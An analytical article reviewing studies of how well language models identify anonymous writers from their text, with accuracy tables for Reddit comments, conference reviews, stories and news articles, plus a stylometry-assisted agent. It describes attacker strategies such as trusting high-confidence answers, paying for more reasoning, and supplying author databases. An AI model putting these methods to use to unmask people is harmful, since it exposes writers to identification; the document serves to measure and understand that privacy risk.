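Fable 5.2 also beat Opus 5.5 on the private reviews, so contamination can't be the only reason for its lead. But the lead was much larger on Reddit than on the ICML reviews. Newer training data or better knowledge of Reddit users might explain some of that difference. Fable 5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

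Refusals also affect these scores. Fable 5.2 declined to answer for about 1% of the Reddit comments in the main test, but for about a quarter of them when the researchers used the same model through a different product. Scores from that product would have reflected its safeguards as well as the model's ability.

### Which Reddit comments?

The 31% for Reddit is an average over comments with at least 200 words of the user's own text. Desai and colleagues had Claude suggest communities likely to contain enough long, recent posts. The sample came from 32 communities, most of them about programming, science or academic questions. The researchers left out moderators, likely bots, obvious clues to the username, self-promotion and sensitive disclosures. The model saw only the text of the comment.

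They grouped the comments by how many times the user had posted or commented in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026.

| User's posts and comments in that community | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 69% in the last row applies to only 13% of the sample. Fable 5.2 was right on 12% of the 616 comments in the first two rows, which make up about half the sample. The count also leaves out what a user wrote in other communities, so someone in the first row may have posted a great deal elsewhere on Reddit.

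Very active users also raise the average by supplying more comments. The average falls from 31% to 24% when each of the 860 users for whom Fable 5.2 gave an answer counts equally. The model named 26% of those users at least once.

Identification rates varied as much between communities as between users. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a C++ programming community, but only 13% in one for anthropology questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may include more programming discussions in their training data because these help models write code. If so, two people who post equally often could face very different risks of being identified, depending on how useful a company finds their topics for training.

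Reddit displays the username on an ordinary comment, so a model's ability to guess it matters when the same person posts without it, for example from a throwaway account. But the test used comments from people's regular accounts. Its score, like the one for Lermen and colleagues' split accounts, therefore probably overstates how well a model would identify someone who opens a separate account to keep a secret. The test also excluded sensitive disclosures, which people have the most reason to post anonymously.

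Even a correct answer gives the attacker only a username. The attacker must still link it to a real name, unless the user has already linked the two in public.

### Familiarity as a stand-in for exposure

Because the training data is secret, Desai and colleagues looked for indirect signs of exposure. For fiction, they used the number of ratings an author's books had on Goodreads, a website for readers. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4% of the 71 stories by people with no Goodreads profile, half of the 28 by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by people with more than 10,000.

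A simpler method predicted success better where the researchers could compare the two. They gave the model only a name or username, asked it to rate how familiar the name was from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Opus 5.5 named the author for one of the 135 stories whose writers it rated below 1.5, and for 32 of the 34 whose writers it rated very familiar. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0.

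On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings of its familiarity with each account separated the accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of recent posts. But a high rating didn't guarantee identification. Opus 5.5 named the author for 44% of comments by users it rated 1.5 or higher, compared with 4% of comments by everyone else.

These ratings are only a proxy for training exposure. A model may recognise a name from newspaper coverage even if its training data contains little of that person's writing. Well-known authors may also have more distinctive styles, and heavy Reddit users may write about narrower subjects. Either difference would make these writers easier to identify even if exposure were equal.

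Other evidence supports exposure as an explanation. One model's familiarity ratings predict another model's success, so the ratings don't just reflect the first model's quirks. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 35% of public reviews by people Argon rated as familiar and 4.5% of the others.

The researchers also counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. This count correlated at 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success at attributing that person's reviews, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers and 0.11 for citations. The correlation is modest, and Dolma isn't the data Anthropic used for training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a person's writing and one without it, and give both the same unpublished text.

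Another experiment reversed the task by giving Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a community, and asking it to write two comments in that user's style. The researchers then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. So the model has learned some connection between certain usernames and a way of writing, or at least a set of subjects. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, they could match what it associates with a username without closely resembling the user's real comments.

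### More reasoning for half-remembered writers

A model may contain information about a writer and still fail to retrieve it. Desai and colleagues used 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts to test whether more reasoning helps. The table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy at its lowest, high and maximum effort settings.

| Familiarity with the account | Low | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 8% |
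| A little familiar | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 89% |

Extra reasoning made no difference for accounts the model knew very well, because it already named about nine in ten. It helped most with accounts the model knew only a little. But that group has only 19 accounts, and the paper gives two sets of figures for it, a rise from 8.0% to 38.2% in its table and from 8.4% to 44.2% in its text. The second pair matches the paper's paired comparison, which probably includes only comments that received an answer at both settings.

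Fable 5.2's main Reddit result of 31% came from the high effort setting, so an attacker willing to pay for maximum effort might do better, mostly with people in the middle of the range. Benchmarks can also understate risk in this way, because researchers who test thousands of texts have to watch the cost of each answer more closely than an attacker with one target.

### When the model gives 25% confidence

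An attacker needs to know which of the names a model gives to trust. On the recent texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the rest.

These figures cover about 3,100 answers on stories, papers, Reddit comments and public reviews, but not the ICML reviews. At the 25% threshold, the model gave roughly 670 right names and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 87%. Recall is about 22%, because most texts received no answer above the threshold. Those 670 are about four-fifths of all the right names the model gave.

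Neither model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%. It stated 25% or more for 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right.

Desai and colleagues conclude that the strongest model's confident answers are almost always right. This is fair for the highest levels of confidence, since only about nine answers (0.3% of the total) gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of 80% or more. But at the 25% threshold, more than one name in eight was wrong, a serious error rate if somebody acts on the answer.

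This precision depends on the share of writers the model knows, just as precision in a search depends on the match prior. It could be much lower for more obscure people.

Repeating the question is a less reliable check. Over five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. That answer was right for 310 (77%) and wrong for the other 94.

### Content, style and a small field

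ICML reviewers are unusually easy to narrow down. A review of a machine-learning paper almost certainly comes from a machine-learning researcher, and its technical objections may point to a small specialty. A random guess among all 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time. If the subject narrowed the choice to 20 specialists, a guess would be right 5% of the time. The model would have to narrow the candidates for a typical review to about two specialists to reach 55% by guessing.

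Desai and colleagues didn't test how much of the ICML result came from topic or from self-citations, because this would have required a change to their ethics approval. They did look at both in the public reviews, about 7% of which cited the reviewer's own work. If the share was similar at ICML, self-citations could account for at most about 7 of the 55 points.

To test how much topic alone reveals, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of the paper under review and asked who had reviewed it. It named the right person for 2% of 789 public reviews, compared with 28% when it had the full review. A paper's topic is therefore a weak clue to its reviewer. But those reviews came from many scientific fields, and topic may be a better clue within one conference.

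Research papers gave a different result. Given five keywords, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of 34 recent papers. That rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the main text. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the model was asked who works on the topic in the first two cases and who wrote the paper in the third. Abstracts also contain the authors' own sentences, so writing style may account for some of the 53%.

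The extra success with full texts could also come from content rather than style, because a full review contains the reviewer's arguments, preferred methods and sometimes a description of their own work. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described themselves as primarily a wellbeing researcher. Fable 5.2 named the right person and cited this description, a specialist argument about income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. Such explanations are only weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, because a model can produce convincing reasons afterwards. AI rewriting reduced the models' success without eliminating it, which also suggests that they use both content and style.

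This uncertainty limits what we can predict from the 55%. The same reviewers might be much safer writing anonymously about a neighbour or an illness if the models mainly recognise ideas about machine learning, but changing the subject would help less if the models mainly recognise style. Researchers could test this by asking some of these reviewers for unpublished writing on another subject.

### A news agent with its own database

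If a model lacks knowledge of a writer's work, an attacker can supply samples of it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested this on news articles. (They are not the Zhang and Zhang who ran the tournaments on peer reviews.) Their agent used GPT-4.1, a much older model than those in Desai and colleagues' test. The agent first lists possible authors, 20 by default. It then measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary, which the model uses to compare the article with each candidate's work.

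When the agent looked for candidates using web search and the model's own knowledge, its list of 20 included the true author for only 1.2% of 1,000 articles. The researchers then gave it a database of authors and their earlier articles, deliberately leaving some authors out. With the database, the list included the true author for 78.1% of articles, and the agent ranked that person first for 7.8% and in the top three for 15.6%.

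The agent also had trouble picking the right author from its list of candidates. When the true author was on the list, the agent ranked that person first 12.5% of the time. A random choice from 20 names would be right 5% of the time.

The agent did better when the attacker had one suspect. With 500 known articles by that person, its F1 for deciding which test articles were theirs was 0.827, and with ten known articles it was 0.674. Half of the test articles were by the suspect, a far higher share than in most real searches. With ten suspects, the F1 fell to 0.363.

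The researchers don't explain how they chose the target authors, which makes these scores hard to apply to anyone else. A journalist needs a long public record to supply 500 articles, and the score for somebody with ten would be closer to the 0.674. Journalists with a very recognisable voice might also be easier to identify than reporters who write short items in a newspaper's house style.

All the articles were public and had bylines, so GPT-4.1 may have trained on some of them, but it rarely named the right journalist. Fable 5.2 scored much higher, 55%, on unpublished reviews. The two tests used different models, genres and authors, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference. Still, publishing a lot under one's own name doesn't make a writer identifiable to every model.

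### Obscure and prolific writers

Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the tech writer Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word samples of her writing, and it identified her every time. This is an anecdote about one prolific writer, and the model couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

Identification rates can differ widely even within a small group of researchers. Six researchers gave Desai and colleagues reviews they had written themselves. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of those by the other four. The 41% in the results table also covers shorter summaries of other people's reviews, and it is a poor estimate for either group.

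A benchmark's score therefore depends heavily on which authors its designers choose. Suppose one benchmark has 900 comments by Reddit users with 1 to 50 recent posts and 100 by users with more than 500, and another has the reverse. Desai and colleagues measured rates of 13% for the light users and 69% for the heavy users. At those rates, Fable 5.2 would score about 18% on the first benchmark and 63% on the second. The first score greatly understates the risk to the heavy users, and the second greatly overstates the risk to the light users.
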